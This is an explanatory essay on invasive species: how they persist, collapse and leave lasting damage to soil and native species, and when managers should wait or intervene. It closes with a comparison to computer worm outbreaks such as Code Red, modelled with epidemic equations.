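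Repeated introduction probably helps the freshwater snail *Melanoides* persist. *DNA barcoding indicates multiple invasions of the freshwater snail Melanoides tuberculata* reports that the snail is found throughout the aquarium trade, which is probably the main way it spreads. Asian lineages have also invaded Africa, where the species is native. *Recurrent camouflaged invasions and dispersal of an Asian freshwater gastropod* documents them at six localities, all with more than 500 people per square kilometre. The snail can also reproduce without mating and eats many kinds of food, so it is hard to tell how much of its success is due to repeated introduction. If the trade stopped, it would become clear which populations can sustain themselves.

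Some invaders also change a habitat in ways that suit them. Dense water plants help keep a lake clear, and clear water lets through the light they need. Strayer and colleagues cite lakes that shift between a clear state with introduced water plants and a murky state dominated by phytoplankton. This feedback can keep the plants abundant for a long time. As with the rusty crayfish, though, a storm or control programme that removes enough of the plants may end their dominance permanently.

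### Spread that takes more than a century

Most introduced species have not had centuries to spread. In *Regional invasion history and land use shape the prevalence of non-native species*, Liu, Essl and colleagues (2024) combined species lists from nearly 10,000 local communities of birds, mammals and plants around the world with the date each introduced species was first recorded in the region. They concluded that introduced species, especially birds and plants, were still appearing in more communities 200 years after introduction.

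The table gives their estimates of how many years an introduced species needs to reach half of the local communities in a region.

| Land use | Birds | Plants |
|---|---|---|
| Cropland and towns | 75.5 | 85 |
| Plantations and pasture | 168 | about 200 |
| Vegetation regrowing after human use | more than 205 | 134 |
| Natural habitat | more than 205 | about 200 |

The order is believable, at least for cropland and towns, where people introduce many species and keep disturbing the ground. The numbers of years are much less certain, because researchers surveyed each community only once and so knew that a species had arrived by then, but not when. Liu and colleagues used a method designed for events with known dates, and in effect treated the survey date as the arrival date.

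This method can show an increase where there is none. Suppose introduced species always occupy 20 per cent of communities, however long they have been in the region. The method adds each new batch of finds to a running total, as if the species had been absent from those communities until the survey. Its curve would reach 37 per cent at the residence time that only a tenth of the records exceed, and 60 per cent at the time that only a hundredth exceed.

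Liu and colleagues ran a second analysis that avoids this problem. They found that a community was more likely to contain at least one introduced species if the region's introduced species had been there longer on average. The probability was low up to about 50 years and exceeded 50 per cent in every type of land use after 150. But the average residence times reached only about 120 years for birds and mammals and 150 for plants, so this analysis can't confirm that the increase continues for 200 years. When the team fitted a more flexible curve to all the groups together, the increase seemed to level off after about 150 years everywhere except in natural habitat.

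There is good evidence that introduced species keep spreading for more than a century, and weaker evidence that they do so for two centuries. Liu and colleagues recorded where species were present but not how abundant they were, so, as with pondweed, a species could be thinning out at its older sites while it reaches new ones.

### Scarce for decades, then abundant

In September 2009, students on a field trip to Lake Mendota in Wisconsin pulled up a net full of spiny water fleas, an introduced crustacean that nobody had recorded there. The lake already held billions of them. Sediment cores showed that the species had been there for at least a decade, although as many as 200 rounds of sampling had missed it. That many misses could plausibly happen by chance. If each round had a 1 per cent chance of finding the animal, all 200 would miss it about 13 per cent of the time.

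The summer of 2009 was unusually cold, which suited the water fleas. They laid so many eggs that their numbers stayed high even after warm summers returned.

Spear and colleagues use the term sleeper population for an established introduced population that stays scarce and does no noticeable harm, but could surge if its environment changed. This differs from the slow start of ordinary exponential growth. Ten animals that double every year become about 10,000 in ten years without any trigger, whereas a sleeper population stays scarce until something raises its birth rate or lowers its death rate.

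Many kinds of change can cause a long-established introduced population to expand. Introduced fig trees in Florida could not reproduce until the wasps that pollinate them arrived decades later. On Santa Cruz Island in California, grazing livestock kept fennel scarce for more than a century, and the plant took over when people removed the animals. Warming seems to have caused outbreaks of long-established mice on subantarctic islands, where they now attack seabird eggs and chicks.

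Mistaking a sleeper population for a new arrival can lead managers to choose the wrong response. When Mediterranean fruit flies kept appearing in California, officials assumed that each outbreak came from a new introduction and focused on restricting shipping. A later analysis of where and when the flies appeared suggested that they had been breeding in the state all along.

Low numbers after a bust therefore don't prove that an invasion is over. Most of Spear and colleagues' examples are first surges, but a cold summer or a new pollinator could presumably also revive a population that had boomed before. More sensitive surveys would at least show whether the invader is still there. Researchers found Asian carp near Chicago with less than one person-day of work by searching for traces of DNA in the water, while electrofishing had taken 93 person-days.

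Nobody knows how often scarce populations surge. Spear and colleagues list populations that did, but there is no comparable list of populations that stayed scarce or died out unnoticed.

### Islands, lakes and connected regions

Strayer and colleagues suspect that invaders on islands and in lakes are especially prone to busts, partly because they can't easily leave. An isolated invader may also escape its enemies more completely at first, use up its food sooner, and receive few immigrants to replace its losses or add genetic variety. They call for comparisons between isolated and connected habitats to test this hypothesis.

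Levins's equation partly supports the idea that connections between sites help invaders persist, because connections raise the colonisation rate. Immigrants can also reinforce a small population before it dies out, which lowers the extinction rate. *When Local Extinction and Colonization of River Fishes Can Be Predicted* calls this the rescue effect.

Some field evidence supports this. In Guadeloupe, the invasive bladder snail colonised sites at a rate about 65 per cent higher for each standard deviation increase in connection to other water. *Low persistence of a monocarpic invasive plant in historical sites* lists connections to other populations and the distance to the nearest one among the factors that best explained where giant hogweed survived in the Czech Republic. Habitat type and how urban the habitat was also mattered, so the sites differed in more than isolation.

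The introduced birds discussed earlier provide weaker evidence. Their declining populations collapsed more often on islands than on the mainland, but two more mainland collapses would have erased the difference.

Some of the longest invasions by rats and mice are on islands, which does not fit the hypothesis well. Isolation can also protect an invader, because predators, diseases and stronger competitors have trouble reaching it, and Levins's equation leaves out this effect. Linked nests helped tawny crazy ants spread, but then carried a lethal parasite to nearly all of them.

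Scale also complicates comparisons between isolated and connected places. A small lake may be a single site, while a river basin contains hundreds, so an invader will usually survive somewhere in the basin even if local busts are just as common there. A fair test would compare single sites in isolated places with single sites in connected ones. Connections probably help an invader persist across a region, but it is much less clear that they make a bust at any one site less likely.

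### Why a list of survivors can mislead

Using rats, mice, poppies and knotweed as examples of persistence creates survivorship bias, because it leaves out the invaders that died out. Suppose 1,000 invasive species each have a 1 per cent chance of dying out every year. About 50 will survive 300 years by luck alone. If 60 per cent of the original 1,000 could reproduce clonally, about 60 per cent of the survivors could too, and someone looking only at the survivors could easily mistake clonal growth for the reason they persisted.

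To show that a feature helps invaders persist, researchers need to know how common it was among the species that disappeared, and those often left no record. Plants that reached Europe in 1300 and were gone by 1400, for example, are mostly absent from botanists' lists. By an old rule of thumb, about one introduced species in ten establishes itself, and one in ten of those becomes abundant and harmful. Spear and colleagues note that later estimates for each step are as high as 25 per cent for plants and insects and 50 per cent for vertebrates. Even at 50 per cent for both steps, three-quarters of introduced species would never become invasive.

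Seebens, Meyerson and colleagues find in *Biological invasions* that the number of introduced species is rising in every region of the world. That number can rise while many of the earlier arrivals decline, so it doesn't show whether individual invaders persist.

The Guadeloupe survey is a better example to follow because it included scarce and failing species as well as common ones. The version of the model that treated all sites alike predicted with high confidence that seven of the 27 kinds of mollusc would persist and five would die out. Both groups included native and introduced species. The predictions for the other 15 were uncertain.

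Old invaders can still be durable. If half of all invaders had a 2 per cent chance of dying out each year and the other half only 0.1 per cent, nearly all of those left after 300 years would belong to the durable half. Such a survivor could reasonably be expected to last another century, but a species that arrived last year would have only an even chance of being durable.

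## Damage that remains after a collapse

Some of the damage an invader causes may remain after it has declined or gone. Changes that persist in this way are called legacy effects. In *Gone but Not Forgotten?*, Corbin and D'Antonio (2012) reviewed the legacy effects of invasive plants on plant communities, soil organisms, soil chemistry and soil structure. They consider legacies especially likely where an invader has wiped out resident species locally, changed the supply of a resource such as nitrogen, or added to other pressures such as acid rain.

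How long a legacy lasts depends on what it would take to undo it.

| What remains | What would undo it |
|---|---|
| Extinct species | Nothing, unless some individuals survive in captivity |
| Altered soil or sediment | The excess washes out, breaks down or gets used up |
| Depleted seed banks | Native seeds arrive from elsewhere |
| Changed food webs | The missing species return, or others take over their role |
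| New invaders in the gap | The new invaders decline too |

One invader can leave several kinds of lasting damage at once. Where the lupin collapses in Iceland, for example, it leaves extra nitrogen and a second introduced plant that thrives on that nitrogen. A replacement invader can also do more harm than the original, as quagga mussels did when they replaced zebra mussels.

Most of the evidence on plants comes from sites where people removed the invader, because few researchers have studied sites where the population collapsed on its own. The lasting effects may differ, because pulling up a weed disturbs the soil but also removes the nutrients held in the plant, whereas a weed that dies in place rots and returns them to the soil.

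### When removing the cause is not enough

Some damage fades slowly, but some doesn't fade at all because the changed ecosystem keeps itself in its new state. An ecosystem shows hysteresis if it changes at one level of pressure but changes back only at a much lower level. Its condition then depends on its history as well as on current pressure.

A shallow lake is a simple example. Let L be the load of mud and nutrients in the water. Suppose the water's murkiness equals L in a lake without plants, but half of L in a lake full of plants, because the plants hold down the mud and take up nutrients. Suppose also that the plants need a murkiness below 50 to get enough light. A lake that has plants will keep them until L reaches 100, but a lake that has lost its plants won't regain them until L falls below 50.

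In an ordinary year the load L is 70, so the lake has plants and a murkiness of 35. Then an introduced fish digs up the mud and raises L to 120. The murkiness rises to 60, which kills the plants, and without them it rises to 120. Some years later the fish die out and L returns to 70, but without plants the murkiness only falls to 70, which is still too high for them to grow back. To restore the lake, someone would have to keep L below 50 until the plants grew back, after which L could safely return to 70. If the usual load had been 40, the plants would have come back without help.

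In the first few years, hysteresis and slow recovery look the same. One way to distinguish them is to push the ecosystem towards its old state for a while, then stop and see whether it stays there.

### Soil, seeds and the next weed

Nitrogen-fixing trees and shrubs may leave legacies because, like the lupin in Iceland, they enrich the soil with nitrogen. Corbin and D'Antonio (2004), in *Effects of Exotic Species on Soil Nitrogen Cycling*, distinguish between the total stock of nitrogen in the soil and the rate at which it moves between soil and plants. An invader that changes only the rate may leave no long legacy, since the rate can change back once other plants grow, but an enlarged stock has to drain away. If the soil loses 5 per cent of the remaining excess each year, half will be gone in about 14 years and 90 per cent in about 46.

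Field measurements cover much shorter periods. In *Acacia saligna's soil legacy effects persist up to 10 years after clearing*, Nsikani, Novoa and colleagues (2017) studied an Australian wattle that has invaded the naturally acidic, nitrogen-poor sands around Cape Town. At each of three sites, they compared soil from dense stands, ground that managers kept free of the tree, and ground that managers had cleared two, six or ten years earlier.

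The wattle made the soil less acidic, raising its pH by 0.6 to 1.8. Cleared ground still had a pH up to 1.76 higher than uninvaded ground, which means nearly 60 times fewer hydrogen ions. Nitrate levels under living wattles were no higher than on uninvaded ground, but after clearing they were higher by 2.16 to 4.35 milligrams per kilogram. Dead roots and litter release nitrogen as they rot, so a collapse without clearing could also raise nitrate levels.

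The ten-year figure comes from a single site, the only one managers had burned after clearing. The study had one site for each age of clearing, so it can't show whether the legacy was fading. Corbin, Sandoval and colleagues (2016) called the duration of such nitrogen legacies unresolved.

Extra nitrogen tends to favour fast-growing weeds over native plants adapted to poor soil. *Barriers to ecosystem restoration presented by soil legacy effects*, a review of nitrogen-fixing trees and shrubs by Nsikani, van Wilgen and Gaertner, lists these weeds as one of five obstacles to recovery. The others are the nitrogen itself, altered soil microbes, a shortage of native seeds, and the invader's dormant seeds, which can start the invasion again. Native seeds run short because native plants that survive under the invader's canopy often fail to mature or flower. The review found only 41 publications on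 these obstacles, and little evidence that several of them prevent recovery.

The damage an invader leaves can also get worse after it has gone. Grove (2018), in *Soil impacts after Scotch broom removal*, reports that Douglas fir seedlings grew larger in soil recently cleared of broom, a nitrogen-fixing shrub. Once the broom had been gone for about two years, the seedlings grew poorly, a problem that a survey in the first year would have missed. Introduced herbs had spread over the same period, and Grove suggests competition from them as a possible reason.

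Weeds can replace an invader even when it doesn't fix nitrogen. For *Invasion Shadows* (2017), Tekiela and Barney pulled up the Asian grass *Microstegium* from 22 small forest plots in Virginia each summer for three years. More than half of their individual measures of soil and light stayed close to the levels in invaded plots. The cleared plots gained four or five more plant species than the invaded plots, but many of the new species were weeds. The resulting community resembled neither invaded nor uninvaded forest. Tekiela and Barney could not tell whether the weeds came because the grass was gone or because pulling it up had disturbed the ground. In *Beyond Control* (2026), Fuentes-Lillo found that removing invasive lodgepole pines improved physical conditions in two ecosystems, but that legacy effects still strongly limited the recovery of biodiversity.

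The supporting information for *Leaving a trace*, a meta-analysis of 46 studies, reports effects as ratios, presumably of formerly invaded ground to uninvaded ground. Plant cover or biomass was 29 per cent lower on average, while the number of species showed no clear change. The reduction was about 20 per cent for legacies less than five years old and 39 per cent for older ones. This doesn't establish that the reduction grows with time, because the confidence intervals overlap widely and the two groups probably come from different sites. Soil nutrients were 41 per cent higher in the older group, but that result shows signs of publication bias.

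### The tree snails of the Society Islands

Extinction is the one kind of damage that is always permanent. In the Society Islands of French Polynesia, a snail released to control another invasive snail caused extinctions. The giant African snail, a crop pest, escaped from a snail farm on Tahiti in 1967. Officials released the predatory rosy wolf snail (*Euglandina*) on Tahiti in 1974 and on Moorea in 1977, on the recommendation of the South Pacific Commission, a regional body.

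The predators also ate the islands' native tree snails, which breed slowly and had no known natural predators. Clarke, Murray and Johnson (1984), in *The Extinction of Endemic Species by a Program of Biological Control*, reported that the predator was spreading across Moorea at about 1.2 kilometres a year and eliminating the tree snails as it went. By 1987 the snails seemed to be gone from the island. Coote and Loève (2003) summarised the losses across the Society Islands in their title, *From 61 species to five*. Searchers have since found more survivors, but Gerlach (2026), in *Extinction accounts*, still estimates that at least 75 per cent of the species were lost from the wild, most of them within a decade.

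The timing is strong evidence that the predator was responsible. On Huahine, tree snails were abundant in 1991, before the predator arrived, and almost none were left by 1994, after it had. Tree snails had also survived earlier heavy losses to collecting. The biologist Henry Crampton took about 400,000 of them from across the islands in the early twentieth century, yet researchers found no notable decline in 1962.

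Gerlach calculates that the predators on Raiatea in 1992 could eat at least 45,450 tree snails per hectare in a year, more than the highest density before the invasion, which was 36,667 per hectare. The comparison leaves out births, but the tree snails at the invaded sites did vanish within about two years.

The release may not even have helped control giant African snails, the pest it targeted. Gerlach, Barker and colleagues (2020), in *Negative impacts of invasive predators used as biological control agents*, found no sound evidence that the predator controlled them anywhere. On Tahiti the pest declined at about the time the predator arrived, but on Huahine, Raiatea and Tahaa the decline began before the predator arrived.

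The predator population then collapsed too. Raiatea had up to 4,000 predators per hectare in 1991, but they were rare in every valley by 2004. In 2017, searchers found only old shells in Raiatea's lowlands and on four other islands. The predators may have run out of prey, although their numbers surged again in some Tahitian valleys around 2007. If an invader collapses because it has destroyed its food, most of the damage comes before the collapse, as on St Matthew Island, where the lichen was gone before the reindeer starved.

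Tree snails used to graze algae and fungi off leaves, and according to Gerlach, no other animal has taken over this role. Gerlach adds that the forests have become less healthy since the snails disappeared, though this could have other causes. Another introduced snail-eater, the New Guinea flatworm, had reached Tahiti by 2006.

### Recovery after an invader has gone

Some of the surviving tree snails have recovered as the predator has become scarce. By 2012, one population on Moorea had returned to its pre-invasion density, with a similar share of adults. It later thinned out, probably because the snails moved. Searchers found no dead shells there, and in 2026 they discovered another group about 300 metres away. Conservationists have also used captive breeding to return one species, *Partula tohiveana*, to the wild, although its captive stock had once fallen to four individuals.

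Forests can recover too. Hughes, Uowolo and Togia (2012) describe how native forest in American Samoa recovered after the removal of *Falcataria moluccana*, an invasive tree. The tree fixes nitrogen, so even nitrogen-fixing invaders don't always prevent native plants from returning. Le Roux and colleagues (2024) found that invasive African olive affected native Australian legumes by altering the soil, but that these effects did not persist. Both studies are among those behind *Leaving a trace*. By contrast, Maclean and colleagues (2018) could still detect a past rhododendron invasion in the forest-floor plants decades after people had removed the rhododendron.

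Recovery seems most likely where native species survive nearby and the invader hasn't built up a large stock of something that disappears slowly. The studies don't show how often both conditions hold, because researchers chose the sites for many different reasons.

### Peak numbers and duration

A short boom can do more or less lasting damage than a long one, depending on how the damage arises. Suppose one nitrogen-fixing weed covers 80 per cent of a meadow for 3 years and then disappears, while another covers 20 per cent of a similar meadow for 30 years. A rare native herb in both meadows dies out if a weed covers more than 40 per cent of the ground, and each percentage point of weed cover adds one kilogram of nitrogen per hectare per year. The herb dies out only in the first meadow, but the second gains more nitrogen, at 600 kilograms per hectare compared with 240.

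The first weed eliminates the herb and adds 240 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, while the second spares the herb but adds 600 kilograms. If the soil loses 5 per cent of the excess each year, then 30 years after each invasion began, the first meadow has about 58 kilograms of extra nitrogen per hectare left and the second about 311. The invasion's peak determines whether the herb survives, but its duration matters more for the soil. Knowing only that the first weed collapsed is therefore not enough to tell which meadow is in worse condition.

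The threshold of 40 per cent is realistic for at least one plant, *Microstegium*. Tekiela and Barney cite earlier work in which many of its effects appeared only once it covered about 40 per cent of the ground. When they sowed it in uninvaded forest, it reached only 20 per cent cover in three years and did not change the plant community.

When it numbered thousands per hectare, the predatory snail eliminated most tree snail populations within two years of reaching them. It has been on Tahiti for half a century, but Gerlach thinks that at today's low numbers it kills too few tree snails to eliminate the survivors.

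How long an invasion lasts matters more when losses build up gradually. This may be why Thakur and colleagues found larger losses of native plant diversity where invasive plants had been present longer. But some damage is done early. Grove found that broom's effects on soil nitrogen, root fungi and Douglas fir growth did not change with the age of the invasion, so the soil may be no worse off after an old stand is removed than after a younger one is.

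## Whether managers should wait for a decline

If an invader is going to collapse on its own, controlling it may waste money. Control also fails often and sometimes harms native species, so some writers recommend leaving most invaders alone. Ecologists who have reviewed the known collapses mostly reject this advice, partly because it is hard to predict which invaders will decline.

### The case for leaving invaders alone

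Cooling's report that Argentine ants were disappearing from New Zealand seemed to mean that the country could save a lot of money. The Economist's *Boom and bust*, published in December 2011, said the government had expected to spend perhaps NZ$68 million a year on controlling the ants, and that a natural collapse would be "a tidy saving". But *Populations of invasive ants die out naturally* (2011), a press release about the research, says the ants cost the country up to $68 million a year. If that figure includes damage, waiting would save much less, because the ants keep doing damage for the 10 to 20 years before they collapse.

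Pearce (2015), an environmental journalist, argues more broadly in *The New Wild* that most introduced species either die out quickly or become "model eco-citizens" that pollinate crops, spread seeds and feed native animals. He grants that rats and cats have done terrible harm on small islands, but thinks trying to keep out every foreign species may weaken nature. The Economist's *In defence of invaders*, an editorial from the same year, called taking on the invaders "a useless gesture", though it made exceptions for the Nile perch, pathogens and farm pests.

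Ken Thompson, an ecologist at the University of Sheffield, is more concerned with the harm that control can do. *‘Where Do Camels Belong?’ explores invasive species*, a Science News review of his 2014 book, gives the example of spotted knapweed, which has spread across the United States since the late 1800s. People released European flies to control it, but deer mice ate the flies, multiplied, and then ate the seeds of native plants. The knapweed still flourishes. Thompson doesn't defend every invader, and thinks Guam would be better off without brown tree snakes.

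The knapweed case is a good reason to consider the side effects of control, but not to expect a decline, since those side effects would matter just as much if the invader were certain to stay.

Pearce may well be right about introduced species as a whole, since most of them never become abundant. But managers seldom have to deal with a typical introduced species. Even if only ten in every 1,000 become serious pests, a manager can't infer from this whether one of those ten will decline. Similarly, the University of York's *Non-native plants are ‘not a threat’ to floral diversity* (2015), which reports a comparison of British plant surveys from 1990 and 2007, is reassuring about non-native plants in general, but a national survey can't rule out serious losses where one of them grows densely.

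### The reply

Simberloff and Gibbons accept a possible collapse as a reason to do nothing only for the few species known to collapse repeatedly. They add that an invader may do lasting damage before it crashes. Even for these species, collapses in one country are weak evidence that the same will happen in another. Canadian pondweed seems to boom and bust repeatedly, yet it remains highly invasive in New Zealand.

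Strayer and colleagues call it "particularly unwise" to do nothing on the assumption that a troublesome invader will soon disappear. They say that doing nothing may be appropriate for some kinds of boom, but they object to relying on a decline without knowing what would cause it. Darren Ward of Landcare Research called it dangerous to wait one or two decades for the ants to disappear.

### What a possible collapse is worth

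A simple calculation shows how much the chance of a collapse should affect the decision. Suppose an invader does one unit of damage a year. Among the introduced birds described earlier, 16 of 68 populations collapsed, and the collapses lasted 7.1 years on average. If the invader has the same prospects and does no damage while its numbers are down, the expected saving from waiting is

(16/68) × 7.1 ≈ 1.7 units

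That is less than two years' damage. The number is only an illustration, because it comes only from birds, and the 16 in 68 chance is over each population's whole record, not a fixed number of years.

To compare waiting with control, let H be the number of years that managers are planning for, p the chance of a collapse and L its length in years. Let C be the cost of control and q the chance that it works, and assume that successful control ends the damage at once. Waiting then costs H − pL on average. Control costs C, and if it fails, the invader still does an average of H − pL in damage. Control is therefore the better choice if

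C < q(H − pL)

The table shows the highest cost at which control is worthwhile over 20 years. Unless otherwise stated, the figures are for control that is certain to work and damage that stays at one unit a year.

| Assumptions | Most that control is worth, in units |
|---|---|
| The invader never collapses | 20 |
| Collapse as in the birds | 18.3 |
| Collapse as in the birds, control works half the time | 9.2 |
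| Collapse as in the birds, control works one time in ten | 1.8 |
| Certain and permanent collapse after 14 years | 14 |
| Certain and permanent collapse after 2 years | 2 |
| Collapse as in the birds, damage grows by 10 per cent a year | 52 |
| Collapse as in the birds, control also prevents a permanent loss worth 30 units | 48.3 |

With the bird figures, the chance of a collapse lowers the value of control by only 8 per cent. The chance that control fails matters far more. A collapse changes the decision substantially only if it is both very likely and expected soon.

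According to Ensia, eradication may not be cheaper than adapting to an invader if it turns into a "never-ending war". Suppose suppressing the invader costs half a unit every year, or 10 units over 20 years. That is worth paying if suppression is sure to succeed. If it has an even chance of failing, it is worth paying for only if managers can tell early that it is failing and stop.

It is therefore crucial to know how often control succeeds. Simberloff (2017) cites 251 eradications of invasive mammals on 181 islands. He also describes kochia, a weed that reached Western Australia in 1990 and by 1993 covered 3,200 hectares scattered over 900 kilometres. A campaign begun in 1992 cut this area to 139 hectares by 1995 and eradicated the weed by 2000. These cases show that control can work, even against an invader that has spread widely, but not how often it fails, as it did with the lake trout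 in Yellowstone.

Waiting is more expensive when an invader is spreading, because both the annual damage and the cost of control grow with the invaded area. Annual damage that starts at one unit and grows by 10 per cent a year adds up to 57 units over 20 years. If clearing the invader costs 5 units now and that cost also rises by 10 per cent a year, clearing it in ten years will cost 13 units, and by then the invader will have done about 16 units of damage.

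Irreversible harm strengthens the case for controlling an invader only while control can still prevent that harm. In the Society Islands, for example, the predatory snail population collapsed only after most of the tree snails were gone. Once an invader has done its permanent damage, there is less to gain from removing it.

### What delay has cost

Research on spending suggests that managers already wait too long. Cuthbert, Diagne and colleagues (2022), in *Biological invasion costs reveal insufficient proactive management worldwide*, found that management begins an average of 11 years after the first reports of damage. They estimate that these delays have added about $1.2 trillion to the cost of invasions worldwide. Spending on management reached about $4.2 billion a year in the 2010s, but the cost of damage was still 10 to 100 times higher. Delay probably costs much less for a randomly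 chosen new arrival than these totals suggest, because economists mostly record the costs of species that turned out to be expensive.

One way to estimate the cost of delay is to assume that the total damage to date follows a logistic curve, so that the damage in each year rises to a peak and then falls. Let D be the damage in a given year without control, M the spending on control, and E the damage that each dollar prevents. The total cost that year is

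T = D − EM + M

so control pays for itself if E is above 1. The cost of delay is the difference between the totals for an early and a late start, added up over all the years.

Researchers have applied this method to *Aedes* mosquitoes, which spread dengue and other viruses. Damage was first recorded in 1921 and spending on control in 1976. They estimated that starting control in 1976 cost $4.6 billion more than starting in 1969 would have. Starting in about 1981 would have cost an extra $16 billion, and never starting would have cost $32 billion. Delay cost little for nearly fifty years, but its cost then rose steeply within about a decade. The exact amounts depend heavily on the fitted curve, since nobody observed how much damage the mosquitoes would have done without control.

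In this model, the yearly damage eventually falls almost to zero even if nobody intervenes. But cumulative damage follows a logistic curve, so half of the total has been done by the time the yearly damage peaks. Managers who wait for the decline can prevent at most the other half.

### Attacking the invader when its numbers are low

Managers can also take advantage of a bust to eradicate the remaining population. Aagaard and Lockwood note that eradication is usually much more successful against small populations, so even a brief collapse can be a good time to act.

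Liebhold and Tobin (2008) explain that sparse populations can die out through chance or Allee effects. In the earlier example of 1,000 ant nests with an Allee threshold of 50, managers would have to destroy more than 950 nests before a bust, but destroying 51 of the 100 left after a 90 per cent bust would be enough. However, Liebhold and Tobin were writing about newly established populations, which often occupy a small area. The survivors of a bust may be scattered across the invader's former range, and therefore much harder to find.

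Confirming that the last individuals have gone also takes repeated searches. At the lower end of Ward's estimate, each search has a 50 per cent chance of finding Argentine ants that are present. Five independent searches would then all miss them about 3 per cent of the time.

Leaving a small remnant alone is risky, since four of the 16 collapsed bird populations recovered. If a remnant has the same one-in-four chance of recovery, and a recovered population would do 12 more units of damage, eradicating the remnant is worth up to 3 units, provided that the eradication is sure to work. That is much less than control was worth before the bust, though eradication may have become cheaper by an even larger factor. A long quiet period does not make a remnant safe either. Ricciardi (2013) reports in *Invasive Species* that a mussel from the Red Sea stayed rare for about 120 years before it formed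 dense colonies on Israel's Mediterranean coast.

Aagaard and Lockwood suggest that managers adjust the definition of a collapse to suit the decision. Managers planning an eradication needn't wait three years to confirm that numbers are staying down, because low numbers help even if they don't last. Those thinking of moving money away from a declining invader might reasonably demand near certainty that it has collapsed, since a rebound would mean they had missed their best chance to act.

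### Signs that a bust is coming

Managers need early warning of a bust to time an eradication well, but the standard tests confirm one only years after it happens. Besides the fencing experiments described earlier, Strayer and colleagues suggest checking whether the invader's food is running out.

Strayer and colleagues also cite research on ecosystems near a tipping point, where a population recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Suppose departures from the usual population size shrink at a rate λ per year, while random shocks of constant strength keep causing new ones. The variance of the population size is then proportional to 1/λ, and the correlation between one year and the next is e^(−λ). If λ falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance grows tenfold and the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. Managers could therefore watch for counts that swing more widely and take longer to return to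 normal. However, both quantities are hard to estimate from a dozen yearly counts, and a new disease or a severe winter can destroy a population that showed no such signs.

A drop in body size might also warn managers of an approaching bust, but a bust does not always follow. The reindeer on St Matthew Island were much lighter by the summer before their crash. The zebra mussels in the Hudson also became smaller on average, but their numbers did not fall.

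### When waiting is defensible

Waiting is easiest to defend when the same species has repeatedly collapsed in similar places and the population is near the age at which others collapsed. The invader should also not be spreading, and the ecosystem should be likely to recover from the damage. The case for waiting is stronger if control would probably fail or would harm native species.

Whether to wait also depends on the expected cause of the decline. Strayer and colleagues think that busts caused by a build-up of natural enemies are likely to last, whereas those caused by succession are only local or temporary. But even a deadly enemy may not reduce a population for good, as Australia's rabbits showed when they recovered from two viruses. Managers who wait should therefore keep monitoring the population, and should decide in advance what increase in numbers or range would make them start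 control.

An Argentine ant infestation that has occupied an Auckland suburb for twelve years comes close to meeting these conditions. New Zealand populations have lasted about 14 years on average, and other ants seem to recover afterwards. Waiting a few more years could be reasonable, as long as people don't carry the ants elsewhere. Waiting would be much harder to justify if the same ants had just reached an offshore island. Landcare Research expects them to do serious harm in such places, the infestation might last well over a decade, and the sea would help keep the ants from returning after eradication.

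## Computer worms and botnets from outbreak to persistence

Some computer worms have multiplied and dwindled much as invasive species do, and others are still spreading years after their authors abandoned them. Worms spread without anyone having to open a file or click a link. Some worms build botnets, networks of remotely controlled machines that can send spam or flood a website with traffic until it fails.

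A worm can infect only machines with a particular weakness, such as a bug or an unchanged factory password. These machines are its habitat. A patch, a software update that fixes a bug, shrinks that habitat.

### Vulnerable, infected and repaired machines

The disease model described earlier needs only a few changes to describe a worm. Let V be the number of vulnerable machines, I the number of infected ones and R the number of repaired ones:

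dV/dt = n − cVI + (1 − f)yI

dI/dt = cVI − yI

dR/dt = fyI

Here n is the number of new vulnerable machines that people connect each day, c measures how readily the worm infects them, and y is the rate at which people clean infected machines. A fraction f of the cleaned machines also get a patch, and the rest become vulnerable again.

As before, the infection grows only while the number of vulnerable machines is above a threshold, in this case y/c. Growth can therefore end because the worm has infected most of the vulnerable machines, because people patch the rest before it reaches them, or because they clean infected machines faster. Defenders can also seize the servers that control a botnet. This may slow the spread if the worm depends on those servers, but it doesn't clean any machines.

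If nobody connects new vulnerable machines, the infection eventually dies out, though slowly if f is small, because most cleaned machines catch the worm again. Otherwise, provided the worm spreads readily enough to keep going, the number of infected machines settles at

I = n/(fy)

Suppose people connect 100 vulnerable devices a day, clean infected ones after 20 days on average, and patch half of those they clean. The number of infected devices then settles at about 4,000. Patching every cleaned device would halve that number. The infection rate, c, doesn't affect it, so a worm that spreads ten times faster causes a larger initial outbreak but leaves the same number of devices infected in the long run.

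### Networks with a few very busy machines

These equations assume that any infected machine can reach any vulnerable one. But many viruses of the 1990s travelled by floppy disk or email, so they could reach only people who exchanged files with an infected user. *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) analyses how infections spread when a few machines have far more contacts than the rest.

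In their model, cleaned machines immediately become vulnerable again. The spreading rate, λ, is the rate of infection along each link divided by the rate of cleaning. If every machine has about six links, an infection with λ below about 1/6 dies out, because each infected machine infects fewer than one other before someone cleans it.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani used a network that also averages six links per machine, but in which most machines have three or four and a few have thousands. In a sufficiently large network of this kind there is no threshold. When λ is small, the infected share of machines is roughly

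ρ ≈ 2e^(−1/(3λ))

At λ = 0.1, about 7 per cent of machines stay infected. An average machine infects at most 0.6 others before someone cleans it, but one with 1,000 links can infect up to 100, and some of those infect it again.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because the infected share falls extremely fast as λ falls. It is about 0.25 per cent at λ = 0.05 and one in nine million at λ = 0.02. At the lower value, fewer than one machine in a network of a million would be infected, so in practice the infection would die out. The result also requires the number of links to vary greatly between machines. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, a follow-up, reports that infections behave as they do on ordinary networks if the share of machines with k links falls faster than k⁻⁴.

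The model helps explain why viruses of the late 1990s often lingered at low numbers. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani analysed 814 of these viruses. Many disappeared within two months, but the rest typically lasted 6 to 14 months, even though antivirus software was usually available within weeks. The model is less relevant to worms that try internet addresses at random, because their spread doesn't depend on who knows whom.

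### Code Red and Slammer

Code Red, which infected Microsoft web servers, began spreading on 12 July 2001. Every copy of the first version tried the same list of addresses, so it spread slowly. A version without this flaw appeared on 19 July. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, reports a count of more than 359,000 infected addresses in under 14 hours, with over 2,000 new ones a minute at the peak. At midnight the worm stopped spreading because its author had programmed it to switch to attacking a White House website on the 20th of each month.

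Most of the vulnerable machines were still there, though an ecologist who saw only the counts might have reported a total collapse. When the worm started spreading again on 1 August, it reached about 275,000 addresses by the end of the day. It gained more than 20,000 an hour for much of the afternoon, then slowed as it ran out of targets.

People were slow to patch their machines despite heavy news coverage. Among the machines infected in July, the share that had been patched rose from 32 to 64 per cent only after the second outbreak began. By mid-August, that share was about 66 per cent in the United Kingdom and 13 per cent in China. Restarting a machine removed the worm but did not fix the weakness it exploited, and on 19 July many machines were infected while their owners were installing the patch.

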